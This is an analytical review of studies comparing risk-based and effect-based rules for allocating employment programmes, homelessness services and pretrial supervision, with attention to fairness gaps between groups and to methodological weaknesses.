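The table shows the six programmes in the simulation half. Zezulka and Genin report effects as changes in unemployment, so the table reverses the signs and a positive number means the programme reduced unemployment.

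| Option | People | Became long-term unemployed | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer courses | 446 | 24% | 11.4 points |
| Vocational training | 423 | 28% | 11.1 points |
| Language courses | 723 | 48% | 5.3 points |
| Personality training | 582 | 37% | 1.8 points |
| Employment programmes | 321 | 46% | −1.8 points |
| Job search programmes | 5,868 | 43% | −3.4 points |
| No programme | 23,785 | 41% | |

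Seven in ten places were in job search programmes, which on average made long-term unemployment more likely. The two most effective programmes together took fewer than 3% of the jobseekers.

The estimated effect of language courses depends heavily on unconfoundedness. It is positive, even though people who took a course did worse than people who took nothing, 48% against 41%. Two-thirds of the participants were not Swiss citizens, and non-citizens had much worse prospects to begin with. Adjusting for such differences is credible only if the records contain what caseworkers knew. These records are unusually good in that respect because they include the caseworker's rating of each client's employability.

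For each person and option, the researchers predicted two things, the outcome under that option and the probability of getting it. They combined these into a score:

predicted outcome + (recorded outcome − predicted outcome) / (probability of getting the option).

The second term applies only to people who got the option. It corrects the prediction using their real outcomes, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to get the option, since each of them stands in for many similar people who did not. The average of the scores is right if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities are right. A regression forest, a machine-learning method, then averaged the scores of similar people to estimate each person's outcome under every option.

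The published standard errors for the average effects are around 0.05 points, which is far too small to reflect the uncertainty. The full sample has only 858 people in vocational training, and chance variation in their unemployment rate alone is about 1.5 points. The estimates for individuals must be much less certain.

### Risk sets the order, effects choose the programme

The simulated office first ranks everyone by predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The score uses facts known at registration, including gender and citizenship but not the caseworker's judgement, and classifies about 64% of people correctly. The office then works down one of two lists:

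- Highest risk first, modelled on practice in Flanders.
- Middle risk first, modelled on the Austrian plan. People between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk come first, in descending order of risk, and everyone else follows in random order.

When a person's turn comes, the office either draws a programme at random from those with places left or picks the one with the best estimated outcome for that person. These two rules are meant to represent the worst and best that caseworkers might do if they had the risk score and chose the programme themselves. Each programme's capacity is either the number of people recorded in it or up to five times as many.

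| Who comes first | Programme | Overall rate | Gender gap | Citizenship gap | Overall rate, 5× places | Gender gap, 5× places | Citizenship gap, 5× places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Caseworker's choice | 41.4% | 3.9 | 15.8 | | | |
| Highest risk | Random | 40.0% | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Highest risk | Best estimated | 38.6% | 3.2 | 9.5 | 34.6% | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Middle risk | Random | 40.2% | 3.7 | 11.7 | 38.3% | 2.4 | 9.5 |
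| Middle risk | Best estimated | 38.6% | 3.4 | 9.7 | 34.6% | 1.2 | 5.3 |

Choosing the programme by estimated effect lowers overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points compared with a random choice, and by 3.7 points with five times as many programme places. It also narrows both gaps under either order. When people at highest risk go first and the number of places stays the same, the women's rate falls by 3.2 points to 40.4% and the men's by 2.5 points to 37.2%. With five times as many places, the rates are 35.1% for women and 34.2% for men.

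The order matters much less. Putting people with middling prospects first prevents no more unemployment than putting those at highest risk first, and it leaves slightly larger gaps, so these simulations don't support the efficiency argument for the Austrian plan. But the plan does not widen the gender gap here, as it did in Zezulka and Genin's 2023 toy model. The differences between the two orders are a few tenths of a point, and the researchers report no margins of error for them. The order matters more within some groups. Putting those at highest risk first narrows the gender gap much more among married non-citizens, who have the worst prospects, while putting those at middle risk first does slightly better for groups with better prospects.

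Zezulka and Genin also constrained the risk score to meet two common definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires that the score not depend on gender. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who do become long-term unemployed, the score flag the same share of women as of men. When the people at highest risk are served first and given the best programme, the equal-opportunity score gives a gender gap of 4.1 points, slightly more than the 3.9 in the records. With five times as many places, the gap is 3.0 points. The statistical-parity score gives gaps of 3.9 and 2.6 points, respectively.

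The gap identity explains this. The constraint moves some women down the queue, and the two groups get roughly equal numbers of places in effective programmes. Women then gain 2.7 points instead of 3.2, and men gain 2.9 instead of 2.5.

The paper's figures do not support the further claim in its abstract that fair scores also undermine efforts to lower overall unemployment. The overall rate is 38.6% with or without either constraint, and with five times as many places it is a tenth of a percentage point lower under the constraints. In this simulation, the constraints shift a benefit of fixed size from women to men.

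### What the simulation leaves out

No version of the simulation tests a pure effect-based rule. People are placed in order of risk, and effects only determine which programme each person gets. Suppose a computer course and a language course have one place each. Anna has a risk of 70% and would gain 12 points from the computer course and 11 from the language course. Ben has a risk of 50% and would gain 25 points from the computer course and 2 from the language course. If Anna goes first, she takes the computer course and Ben takes the language course, for a total gain of 14 points. An office that compared all the effects at once would swap them, for a total gain of 36 points.

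Zezulka and Genin suggest that future work drop risk scores and search directly for the best allocation, as Körtner and Bach's rule does on records from the same year.

A second weakness concerns how the simulation evaluates its choices. Zezulka and Genin describe a single set of estimated outcomes, which they used both to pick each person's best programme and to calculate the resulting unemployment. Suppose that all six programmes would lower someone's risk by 5 points, and that each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the six estimates will then average about 10 points, so an office that picks that programme and believes the estimate will, on average, expect about twice the actual benefit.

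Using the same estimates to choose programmes and to score them would exaggerate the advantage of the best programme over a random one, so the 1.5 and 3.7 points should be treated as upper estimates. It would also exaggerate the narrowing of the gap if women are more often near the front of the queue, where more programmes still have places. The results for random choice are not affected, and the comparison between the two orders is probably affected little, since both use the same estimates. The regression forest reduces the problem because its averaging makes extreme estimates less extreme, but Zezulka and Genin say that they did not account for uncertainty in the effects. Splitting the records would address the problem, with one half used to estimate effects for choosing programmes and the other half used to estimate them separately for scoring.

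The size of the predicted improvement is a reason for caution. A fall from 41.4% to 38.6% means about 900 fewer cases among 32,148 people. Going by the average effects in the table, the programmes as recorded added about 60 cases in total. To achieve the predicted fall, the roughly 8,400 existing places would have to prevent long-term unemployment for at least one in ten of the people who filled them, although most of the places are in job search programmes that do harm on average. This is possible because effects vary a great deal between people. But the starting rate comes from the records and the new rates come from a model, so some of the fall could be due to a mismatch between the two.

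The results for five times the places depend most on the assumption of stable effects. There would be about 41,800 places for 32,148 people, so anyone could join a programme, and the order of allocation would only determine who gets into the best courses. Computer courses would take 2,230 people instead of 446. The records cannot show whether the later participants would gain as much as the first when far more of their competitors for jobs had the same certificate.

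The estimated effects are also old. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, studied people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2014 and 2015. For citizens and permanent residents, they found a small positive average effect of a temporary wage subsidy, which is not one of the six programmes in the 2003 simulation.

### Equal shares of each programme

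Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used the 2003 records to study how much employment would be lost if every group received the same share of each programme. They defined four groups by gender and citizenship, and measured employment as months in work during the 31 months after the programme began. They wanted a rule simple enough for a caseworker to follow, so they used a policy tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommended programme. The questions could cover only age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree.

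Leaving gender and citizenship out of the tree does not make the shares equal, because earnings differ between the groups. Bearth and colleagues therefore replaced each person's earnings with their rank within their own group, and did the same for age and degrees. A tree built on ranks treats a woman at the 30th percentile of Swiss women's earnings the same as a man at the 30th percentile of Swiss men's. They then converted the ranks back into francs to make the rule readable, which gives each group its own thresholds.

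| Rule | Months in work | Link between group and programme (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Everyone takes a computer course | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree using gender and citizenship | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree on ranks, with adjusted estimates | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |

Equalising the shares reduces the improvement very little here, because the simulation had no capacity limits. The trees send 80% or more of people on computer courses, which only 1.4% of them actually took. Sending everyone on one achieves 92% of the improvement from giving each person the programme estimated to be best for them. The last row is also likely to be too high, because the same estimates were again used to choose and score the programmes. When places are scarce, one group's extra share has to come from another's,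 and equal shares would probably reduce the improvement more. By the paper's measure, the link between group and programme was weaker under the caseworkers' assignments than under its preferred tree.

Under the reallocation, about 5% of people lost between one and two months of work on average compared with the tree that only left out gender and citizenship, and another 5% gained about as much. Both groups were older than the people whose prospects stayed the same and had earned less before unemployment, about 27,000 francs against 44,000. So the adjustment mostly moved benefits among people with weak prospects.

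Bearth and colleagues do not report the gap in months worked between the groups, and equal shares remove only the prevalence part of the difference in gains. Their results therefore do not show whether the fairer tree would narrow or widen the outcome gap. They also warn that equal shares are the wrong goal when a programme, such as a local language course, exists to meet one group's needs.

### Better predictions or more places

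In the Swiss simulation, multiplying the places narrowed the gender gap far more than improving the choice of programme did. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, made a similar comparison for services that want to reach the people at highest risk. They measured success by the share of those people who get a place:

value = P(gets a place | among the worst-off).

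They then compared two ways of raising it, adding places and improving the predictions:

ratio = (rise in value from more places) / (rise in value from better predictions).

A ratio of 2 means that the extra places are worth buying as long as they cost less than twice as much as the better predictions.

The records cover 274,515 German jobseekers who became unemployed between 2010 and 2015. A machine-learning model trained on the earlier years explained 15% of the variation in how long people who became unemployed in 2015 stayed out of work (R² = 0.15), which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of cases lasted longer than a year. An office using the model to assign places would reach 28% of these cases with places for a tenth of jobseekers, and 56% with places for a quarter. To reach three-quarters of them, it would need places for about 40% of jobseekers, whereas with a perfect model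 it could reach all of them with places for 15%.

At this level of accuracy, adding places for another 10% of jobseekers generally reached more of the worst-off than raising the R² by 0.1. The exceptions were at the extremes. When the model was no better than chance, improving it helped more unless capacity was very small. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed outcomes, small improvements in prediction are most valuable when the model explains almost nothing or almost everything. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper reached 1 to 8% fewer of the worst-off than the full model, and an office could make up the difference with some extra places.

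This is useful guidance for an office that has already decided to ration by risk. It does not help an office choose between a risk-based and an effect-based rule, because a place counts as a success if it goes to someone who will be out of work for a long time, whether or not the place helps them. In the first jobseeker example, giving all the places to people with long spells out of work would score well on this measure but prevent only 10 cases.

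### Reallocating homelessness services

The simulation closest to a full effect-based rule concerns housing. Kube, Das and Fowler, in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, first published in 2019, used records from the homelessness services of a large American metropolitan area. A household could get one of four services:

- Emergency shelter: a bed for a short time.
- Transitional housing: up to two years in shared housing, with a caseworker.
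- Rapid rehousing: up to two years of help with rent.
- Prevention: one-off, short-term help for a household about to lose its home.

The bad outcome was asking for help again within two years of leaving the service. The researchers identified these requests from calls to a regional hotline, so a household counted even if no help was available the second time. A statistical model predicted each household's risk of asking again under each service. For each week in the records, a computer reassigned that week's new households to the services that had room for them, to minimize the total predicted risk.

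Unlike the Swiss simulation, this rule compares every household's outcomes under every service at once. In the earlier example, it would give Ben the computer course.

The model predicted that 43.7% of the 5,095 households would return under the services they actually got, close to the 43.0% who did. It predicted that 31.9% would return under the reassignment. The reassignment lowered the predicted risk for 33% of households but raised it for another 33%. The other 34% kept the same service.

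The winners were mostly worse off than the losers. Their average income was $849 a month, against $1,410 among the losers. They had also called the hotline more often before getting help, waited longer, and had higher rates of substance abuse. Of the households that had come from an emergency shelter, 48% gained and 22% lost. Among those that had been renting without a subsidy, 3% gained and 60% lost, and homeowners fared about the same as renters. The effect-based rule appeared to favour the neediest here, although it was not designed to, because the old system had kept them out of prevention, the service that worked best. Prevention lowered the risk of returning by an average of 11.6 points compared with the other services.

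Prevention, however, is for people who still have a home. After talking to their local partner, the researchers barred the model from offering it to households that were already homeless, about a quarter of the total. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, report the results with this restriction. Across 10,043 households, the predicted share returning falls from 28.4% to 26.0%, a drop of 2.4 points compared with 11.8 in the earlier study. The newer study also had more households and fewer recorded characteristics per household, so the restriction may not account for the whole difference. Still, the first version probably relied on what Zezulka and Genin would call unprecedented decisions.

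The paper reports a 5.57% reduction, which compares the model's prediction for the new allocation with the number of households that actually returned. Comparing the model's predictions for the new and original allocations gives 244 fewer households out of 2,855, or 8.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the same predictions were used to choose the services and to evaluate them.

In the newer results, 35% of households gained, 44% kept their service and 21% lost. Predicted risk fell by an average of 12 points for households that moved from emergency shelter to prevention and rose by an average of 3 points for those that moved the other way. These swaps reduce total predicted risk because the households that give up prevention benefit less from it than the ones that get it. The researchers stress that the swaps still leave some households worse off.

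To limit the harm, Kube and colleagues added a rule that no household's predicted risk may rise by more than 5 points above its risk under the original service. In the newer study, this barely changed the total. In the first study, it raised the predicted share returning from 31.9% to 37.4%, giving up nearly half of the improvement. The cap treats the original allocation as a standard to which each household is entitled. In the first study, the households it protected had higher incomes on average.

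## Studies of services in use: pretrial supervision and employment offices

The simulations reassigned people hypothetically, but in a working service a judge or caseworker decides who gets help, often after seeing a score and sometimes in spite of it. Researchers can use records from these services to check whether groups at the same risk gain equally from help, and to see what officials do with a recommendation.

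### Supervised release in Cook County

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Supervised release falls between the two, and in Cook County it means electronic monitoring. For some years, the county used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime if released. A grid converted the two scores into a recommendation, which was supervision for people above certain cut-offs. Judges could ignore the recommendation. As far as Zhou understands, no empirical evidence informed these recommendations (*Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*).

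Liu and colleagues used the court's published records to estimate how much supervision reduces missed court dates. The records cover released defendants and give their age, main charge, score bands, whether they were supervised and whether they missed court. The comparison was possible because judges often departed from the grid, so some people with the same scores were supervised and others were not.

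As in the Swiss simulation, the researchers predicted each person's outcome under each option and then corrected the predictions with the recorded outcomes. Here the corrections use weights that make the supervised and the unsupervised defendants each resemble the whole group on recorded characteristics. They calculated the effect separately for each race within each band of predicted risk of missing court. The original analysis counts a fall in missed dates as negative, but this report reverses the signs, so a positive effect means fewer missed dates.

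Supervision reduces missed court dates somewhat more in the higher risk bands. Within the bands, however, the effect differs substantially by race and is on average larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. The risk bands therefore do not meet the condition that people in the same stratum benefit equally regardless of their group.

Liu and colleagues mention that the failure may arise because the groups differ in other characteristics, such as age or charge, that change how well supervision works. Wide risk bands could also contribute, but since the effect of supervision grows with risk, they would produce this pattern only if white defendants had higher risks than others within each band.

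A third possibility is that the effects are equal and the estimates are wrong. Suppose supervision lowers everyone's risk of missing court by 5 points. In one band, half the defendants have a stable address and a 20% risk, and the other half have no stable address and a 40% risk. Judges supervise Black defendants without regard to address, but among white defendants they supervise 75% of those with a stable address and 25% of the rest. If the records don't include addresses, the estimated effect is 5 points for Black defendants and 15 for white ones. Zhou considers unconfoundedness "likely untrue" in these data and calls the analysis exploratory. The data also exclude people whom judges kept in jail, so if judges detain Black and white defendants on different grounds, the released defendants in the same band may not be comparable.

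### A risk threshold and an effect threshold

If the estimates are right, the two kinds of rule would select very different people for supervision. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern in Cook County, with 100 released defendants in each group and 60 monitoring places.

| Risk band | Group | People | Risk of missing court | Effect of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Black | 40 | 35% | 4 points |
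| High | White | 20 | 35% | 10 points |
| Medium | Black | 60 | 20% | 2 points |
| Medium | White | 80 | 20% | 6 points |

The risk-based rule supervises everyone in the high band. The effect-based rule supervises only white defendants, including 40 at medium risk.

| Rule | Supervised (Black, white) | Black defendants missing court | White defendants missing court | Gap | Missed dates averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
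| Nobody supervised | 0, 0 | 26% | 23% | 3 | 0 |
| Risk-based | 40, 20 | 24.4% | 21% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Effect-based | 0, 60 | 26% | 18.6% | 7.4 | 4.4 |

The effect-based rule assigns no monitors to Black defendants, which more than doubles the gap in missed court dates between Black and white defendants but spares Black defendants the burden of wearing one. The risk-based rule monitors Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants.

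A training place mostly benefits the person offered it, but pretrial supervision restricts people who have not been convicted of anything. Supervision can also backfire, because closer surveillance catches more breaches of its conditions. Liu and colleagues contrast Cook County's monitoring with a pilot in Queens, New York, that provided counsellors and social services. They also cite conflicting guidance to judges. Under one text, judges should impose the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure court appearance and public safety, which favours considering effects. Under another, limited resources should go to the people least likely to succeed, which favours considering risk.

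To account for the burden of supervision, Zhou assigns a penalty of 100 to each missed court date and 20 to each person supervised, and describes these values as arbitrary. With these values, supervision is worthwhile only for someone whose risk of missing court it lowers by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody in the invented example would qualify, so the best rule would leave all 60 places empty. Empty places would be wasteful in a service that only helps people, but supervision also restricts them, and here its benefit is too small to justify the restriction.

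### Judges between the score and the defendant

A recommendation changes a defendant's outcome only if it changes what the judge does. If the recommendation has no other influence, its effect is

(rise in the chance of supervision) × (effect of supervision).

Suppose supervision would lower a defendant's risk of missing a court date by 10 percentage points. A recommendation that raises the chance of supervision from 20% to 50% averts 3 missed dates per 100 such defendants, while one that raises it only to 30% averts 1. Zhou found that judges often imposed supervision that the grid had not recommended, and that they followed its recommendations to different degrees for different groups, even when the estimated effect was the same. Judges did not have estimates of the effect, so this is not evidence of hostility. But it means a rule that recommends supervision equally across groups can still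 produce unequal supervision.

Zhou then searched for rules that would equalise actual supervision. Equalising it by race substantially reduced supervision of nonwhite defendants, with only a small increase in supervision of white defendants and few additional missed court dates. Much less improvement was possible between men and women.

Those rules used every recorded characteristic. A later version of this work, *Mind the Gap*, looks for small changes to the existing grid instead. That grid recommends the stricter levels of supervision for about 18% of defendants, and a new grid could not exceed that share. It also had to remain a risk-based rule, so if it recommended supervision at one pair of scores, it had to do so at every higher pair. Nobody knows how judges would respond to recommendations the existing grid never made, so the analysis assumes that their responses change gradually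 from one pair of scores to the next and reports the worst case under that assumption.

Under the existing grid, the supervision rates of white and nonwhite defendants differed by 5.7 percentage points. Under a new grid chosen only to minimise the combined cost of missed dates and supervision, they would differ by at most 2.5 points. Separate grids for younger and older defendants would lower the maximum to 2.3 points, or 2.2 with an explicit penalty for disparity. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the estimated effects of supervision to set the cut-offs, which requires no fairness goal.

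The analysis also allows for unrecorded factors that change a defendant's odds of supervision by a factor of up to 1.247, about as much as the new-crime score does once the other recorded characteristics are known. The maximum disparity then rises only to 2.6 points. But hidden factors could have much larger effects. In the example with stable addresses, knowing the address changes a white defendant's odds of supervision by a factor of three.

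### Training in Flanders

Employment offices allow similar studies and have richer records. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) studied people aged 21 to 55 in Flanders who claimed benefits after losing a job between December 2014 and June 2016. It compared 3,640 people who started one of three training programmes within nine months with about 60,000 who started none. Short vocational training lasted about four months on average and long vocational training about seven. Orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation, lasted about one month.

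They estimated effects with a causal forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree splits the sample into groups of similar people and, within each group, compares those who joined a programme with those who did not. The average gives an estimated effect for every combination of characteristics. Their version also penalises splits that leave participants and non-participants dissimilar, because the two differed considerably from the start.

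Over the 30 months after training started, short vocational training added 3.4 months of work on average and long vocational training added one. Orientation training reduced work by 1.4 months. Part of the reason is what economists call lock-in, which means that people in a programme spend less time looking for work. The programme then has to make up for the jobs they would have found in the meantime. Orientation training had large and lasting lock-in effects, even though it was short. Within three months of finishing it, 45% of participants had entered another programme.

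Lock-in also helps to explain why people who would have struggled to find work anyway tend to gain more, because they lose little by searching less. The effects varied with age, education and past unemployment, but above all they were larger for recent migrants who spoke little Dutch. Their advantage lasted after the programmes ended, whereas an earlier Swiss study of a job-search programme found that effects differed between people only in the first six months.

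The offices' own choices did not follow this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 3, Dutch proficiency averaged 2.5 among participants in short vocational training, 2.7 in long vocational training and 2.6 in orientation training, against 2.4 among people who took no programme. Women were 49% of non-participants but 31% of those in short vocational training.

Cockx and colleagues simulated reassigning people to the programmes with the largest estimated gains, without adding any places. In the simulation, time in work rose by nearly 20% over the 30 months, and time in unemployment fell by 8%. The 20% cannot be an average over everyone in the study, because fewer than 6% of them entered the three programmes. Even if every place had added 30 months of work, the average would have risen by only about 11%.

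A caseworker cannot easily check or explain such an assignment, so the researchers also looked for short series of yes-or-no questions that could assign people instead. A rule with four levels of questions achieved about 80% of the gain. A rule with three levels did about as well for employment but reduced unemployment by only 4%. Under the shorter rule, most of the gains in employment came from two groups. People over 28 who were born in an eastern EU country went to long vocational training if they had more than nine months of work experience in Belgium, and to short vocational training otherwise. People from other foreign countries who spoke poor Dutch went to orientation training, although that programme reduced employment on average.

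This case favours an effect-based rule because a disadvantaged group is over-represented among the people who benefit most. If recent migrants have lower employment than natives, sending them more of the places would narrow the gap and raise total employment. However, the simple rule relies on place of birth, which some services may not use.

The estimates depend on unconfoundedness, and the case for it is stronger in the Flemish study than in most. The records contain 54 characteristics, including unemployment histories going back to 1991, and cover most of what caseworkers could see on their screens. They lack past earnings and work done abroad, and the missing information on work abroad matters most for migrants. The researchers also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. They found no sign of hidden selection in the three programmes, overall or among people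 born abroad, but they dropped intensive counselling because it raised doubts. Placebo tests cannot rule out selection on something that first mattered at the time of the assignment, such as how keen a person seemed in the interview.

The study has no estimate of the effect of Dutch language courses, the programme most clearly meant for migrants. Almost everyone who took one was a foreigner with weak Dutch, and there were too few similar people who had not taken one. The results therefore don't show whether the recent migrants who gained from vocational training would have gained more from learning the language.

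The gains for migrants in the study may also not carry over to those who registered later. Until October 2016, someone with enough work experience abroad could qualify for Belgian unemployment benefits after one day's work in Belgium, so these migrants may have had weaker ties to the Belgian labour market than later ones.

### A recommendation that caseworkers ignored

Simulated reassignments assume that staff would carry them out. In a large Swiss pilot evaluated by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could use a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. Liu and colleagues report that caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. Employment did not differ significantly between the jobseekers of caseworkers with and without the tool.

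The result is not evidence that the tool's suggestions were poor. By the formula for recommendations, the effect of a suggestion is the change in what caseworkers do multiplied by the effect of that change, so if caseworkers hardly change anything, the effect is close to zero however good the suggestions are. The pilot does show that putting estimates on caseworkers' screens will not produce the gains found in a simulation, such as the one on Swiss records from 2003.

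### Caseworkers and a risk score in Sweden

Caseworkers may ignore a score because they know something it leaves out. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, tested whether that knowledge improves their decisions, using 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service in 2022. The service's algorithm uses 26 facts, including country of birth and the local unemployment rate, to score each person's chance of finding work within six months. It recommends a programme for people who score below a cut-off and independent job search for everyone else. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score.

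Rambjer assumes that the service cares about both risk and effect, and would like to give places to the people with the highest

α × baseline risk + (1 − α) × effect,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on need. In the first jobseeker example, the places should go to people with long spells out of work if α is above 0.43 and to people with some gaps if it is below. A risk score ranks people correctly for every α only if effects always rise with risk. Otherwise, a caseworker who could recognise large effects might improve on even a perfect risk score.

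The test is possible because jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so each caseworker sees a more or less random mix of people. Private contractors provide the help, so caseworkers influence outcomes mainly by assigning people to programmes. Caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5% of cases, and sent 12.6% of people to programmes, compared with the 9% the algorithm would have sent.

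To study need, Rambjer looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone. If programme places go to those with the worst prospects, the people left out should mostly find work. Nobody can observe how programme participants would have done alone, but caseworkers get similar jobseekers, so their results can be compared. Among people above a given score, some caseworkers left far more to search alone than others did. Extending the trend in outcomes across caseworkers to a hypothetical one who left everyone to search alone gives an estimate of how all the people above that score would have fared without a programme.

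When caseworkers left the same number of people to search alone as the algorithm did, the share of those people who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm. The algorithm beat random assignment by only 1.8 points. It would have done so by 2.8 points if the service had used the score unchanged, but the service raised the cut-off for people who had been unemployed longer, which gave them places ahead of newer jobseekers with worse prospects.

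To estimate the effect of departing from the algorithm's recommendations, Rambjer compared jobseekers whose caseworkers did so often with jobseekers whose caseworkers rarely did. At six months, the full-time employment rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for jobseekers whose caseworker departed at the average rate than for those whose caseworker always followed the algorithm. Their earnings were about 3% lower. Most of the loss came from which people caseworkers sent to programmes rather than how many. After twelve months, the loss in employment was about half as large and no longer distinguishable from zero.

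Lock-in makes the early losses hard to interpret. In Flanders, people in long vocational training had worked an average of 2.8 months by the tenth month, compared with 4.0 for non-participants. By the thirtieth month they had worked 17 months, compared with 16. These are raw averages, but they show how a programme with slow benefits can look harmful in the first year. The Swedish result is therefore strong evidence that departures lowered employment in the short run, but it is only weak evidence that caseworkers misjudged who would gain in the end.

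Some of the reasons caseworkers recorded were sound. People released from job-search assistance because they seemed likely to find work anyway were 6.8 percentage points more likely than the average jobseeker to find work within six months. Those released because they had declined the help were 32 points less likely than average to do so. Allocation rules based on risk or effect don't account for people's willingness to take part, but caseworkers have to deal with it.

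### Natives and immigrants under the Swedish algorithm

The two sources of decisions treated groups quite differently:

| Group | Recommended a programme by the algorithm | Sent to one by caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Rambjer concludes that the algorithm is biased against natives, and that caseworkers corrected most of this bias but introduced one against women. This conclusion rests on a measure under which an assignment is fair if the percentage of each group that gets a place is inversely proportional to the group's average chance of finding work on its own. If natives had a 60% chance and immigrants 50%, and 6.6% of natives got places, a fair assignment would give places to 7.9% of immigrants.

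That standard is questionable for a rule that serves only the people with the worst prospects, because a modest difference in averages can mean a large difference in the shares of people below a low cut-off. If prospects in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, and the immigrants' average were half a standard deviation lower, a perfectly accurate score that selected 6.6% of natives would select about 16% of immigrants. The unequal shares therefore do not prove that the algorithm overstates the immigrants' disadvantage, although it may.

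Caseworkers' departures lowered natives' employment after six months by about 1.6 points at the average rate of departures. The estimated loss for immigrants is 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ by less than their margin of error, so it is unclear whether the employment gap changed. If the estimates are right, the gap narrowed by levelling down, because natives' employment fell more than immigrants'.

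### What chance assignment to an official can identify

The main weakness of the Cook County and Flemish studies is that they require the records to contain everything that officials know. The Swedish design does not require this, but it identifies fewer effects. Two caseworkers will agree about most jobseekers, so comparing them gives the effect of a programme only for the people they would treat differently. It can't give the effect for everyone at a given level of risk, which is needed to check the independence condition.

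It also needs very large samples. Using data on more than 118,000 jobseekers, Rambjer estimates that moving such people from independent search into a programme lowered their six-month employment by 16 points, with a standard error of nearly 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. Splitting the jobseekers into risk bands, and then by group within each band, would make the estimates too imprecise to detect an effect.

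To evaluate its job-search assistance, the Swedish service also assigned some people near the cut-offs at random. This comparison is free of hidden selection, but it covers only people with scores near a cut-off, and an effect-based rule might select mostly people with other scores.

All of these studies also take officials' present habits as given. Zhou assumes that judges would respond to a revised grid much as they did to the old one, and therefore recommends the method only for small changes. Switching from allocating help by risk to allocating it by effect would be a large change. The Swiss pilot came closest to trying this, but caseworkers disregarded its suggestions, so its records do not show the outcome gap that an effect-based rule would have produced.

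## Randomised trials: risk-based and effect-based rules compared

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets help, so nothing a judge or caseworker knows can distort the comparison between treated and untreated people. Researchers can also use a finished trial to evaluate an allocation rule that nobody has tried. Suppose a trial gave training to a random half of 1,000 jobseekers. An analyst picks out the 200 people whom a rule would have selected for training, about 100 of whom were trained in the trial. If 30% of those 100 and 45% of the others became long-term unemployed, the mean effect in this group is 15 percentage points, and the rule would prevent about 30 cases with 200 places. The analyst can use the same data to evaluate any other rule, provided the rule was not designed using the same people.

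This kind of replay assumes that help works as well under the rule as it did in the trial. It cannot show whether a larger programme would cause displacement or whether caseworkers would ignore the rule.

### Do people at high risk gain most?

Services that help the neediest people first often expect those people to gain the most too. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) tests this expectation in five trials from different fields.

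| Trial | Sample analysed | Help tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty in India | 796 households | Large one-off capital grants | Household spending |
| Job training in the United States | 722 people | National Supported Work programme | Income in 1978 |
| Throat pain after surgery | 236 patients | Gargling with a liquorice solution | Pain four hours later |
| Chronic headache | 401 patients | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year |
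| Kindergarten in Tennessee | 3,712 children | Classes of 13 to 17 instead of 22 to 25 | Test scores |

In each trial, they trained a model on the untreated participants to predict everyone's outcome without help, and classed people with poor predicted outcomes as high risk. They then estimated the average effect of help at each level of risk. A positive effect means that help improved the outcome.

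In most of the five trials, people at higher risk appeared to gain more, but in the job-training trial the effect was about the same at every level of risk. The margins of error were wide in all the trials, and there was very little statistically significant evidence that high-risk people gain more. Small samples account for some of this uncertainty. The estimate at each level of risk uses a window of 200 people with similar risk, which is nearly everybody in the throat-pain trial, so a sharp pattern could not have appeared there. People with the same predicted risk also differed greatly in their estimated effects.

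An experiment on Kentucky's system for profiling unemployment claimants is closer to the services that ration by risk. Liu and colleagues cite this 2003 study, by Black and others, for the finding that claimants' predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped them. If so, giving places to the claimants with the longest predicted spells does about as much good per place as a lottery. It can still narrow a gap between groups, as in the earlier example with 60 places, because the group with longer predicted spells gets more of the places.

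Trials in poor countries also give little support to the idea that the neediest gain most. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) reports a trial in Rwanda that compared a child nutrition programme with cash payments. The researchers expected both to work best for children who were most malnourished at the start, but the effects were no larger for them. They also found that choosing between cash and the programme for each person would do little for overall welfare, because of trade-offs between the outcomes each improved.

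### Ranking by effects predicted from recorded features

Even where risk is a poor guide to effects, an effect-based rule can do better only if the recorded features predict who gains. Sharma and Wilder trained a model on one part of each trial to predict effects from features such as age, income and schooling. They then used the other part to compare the mean effect among people selected at random, by highest predicted risk, and by largest predicted effect.

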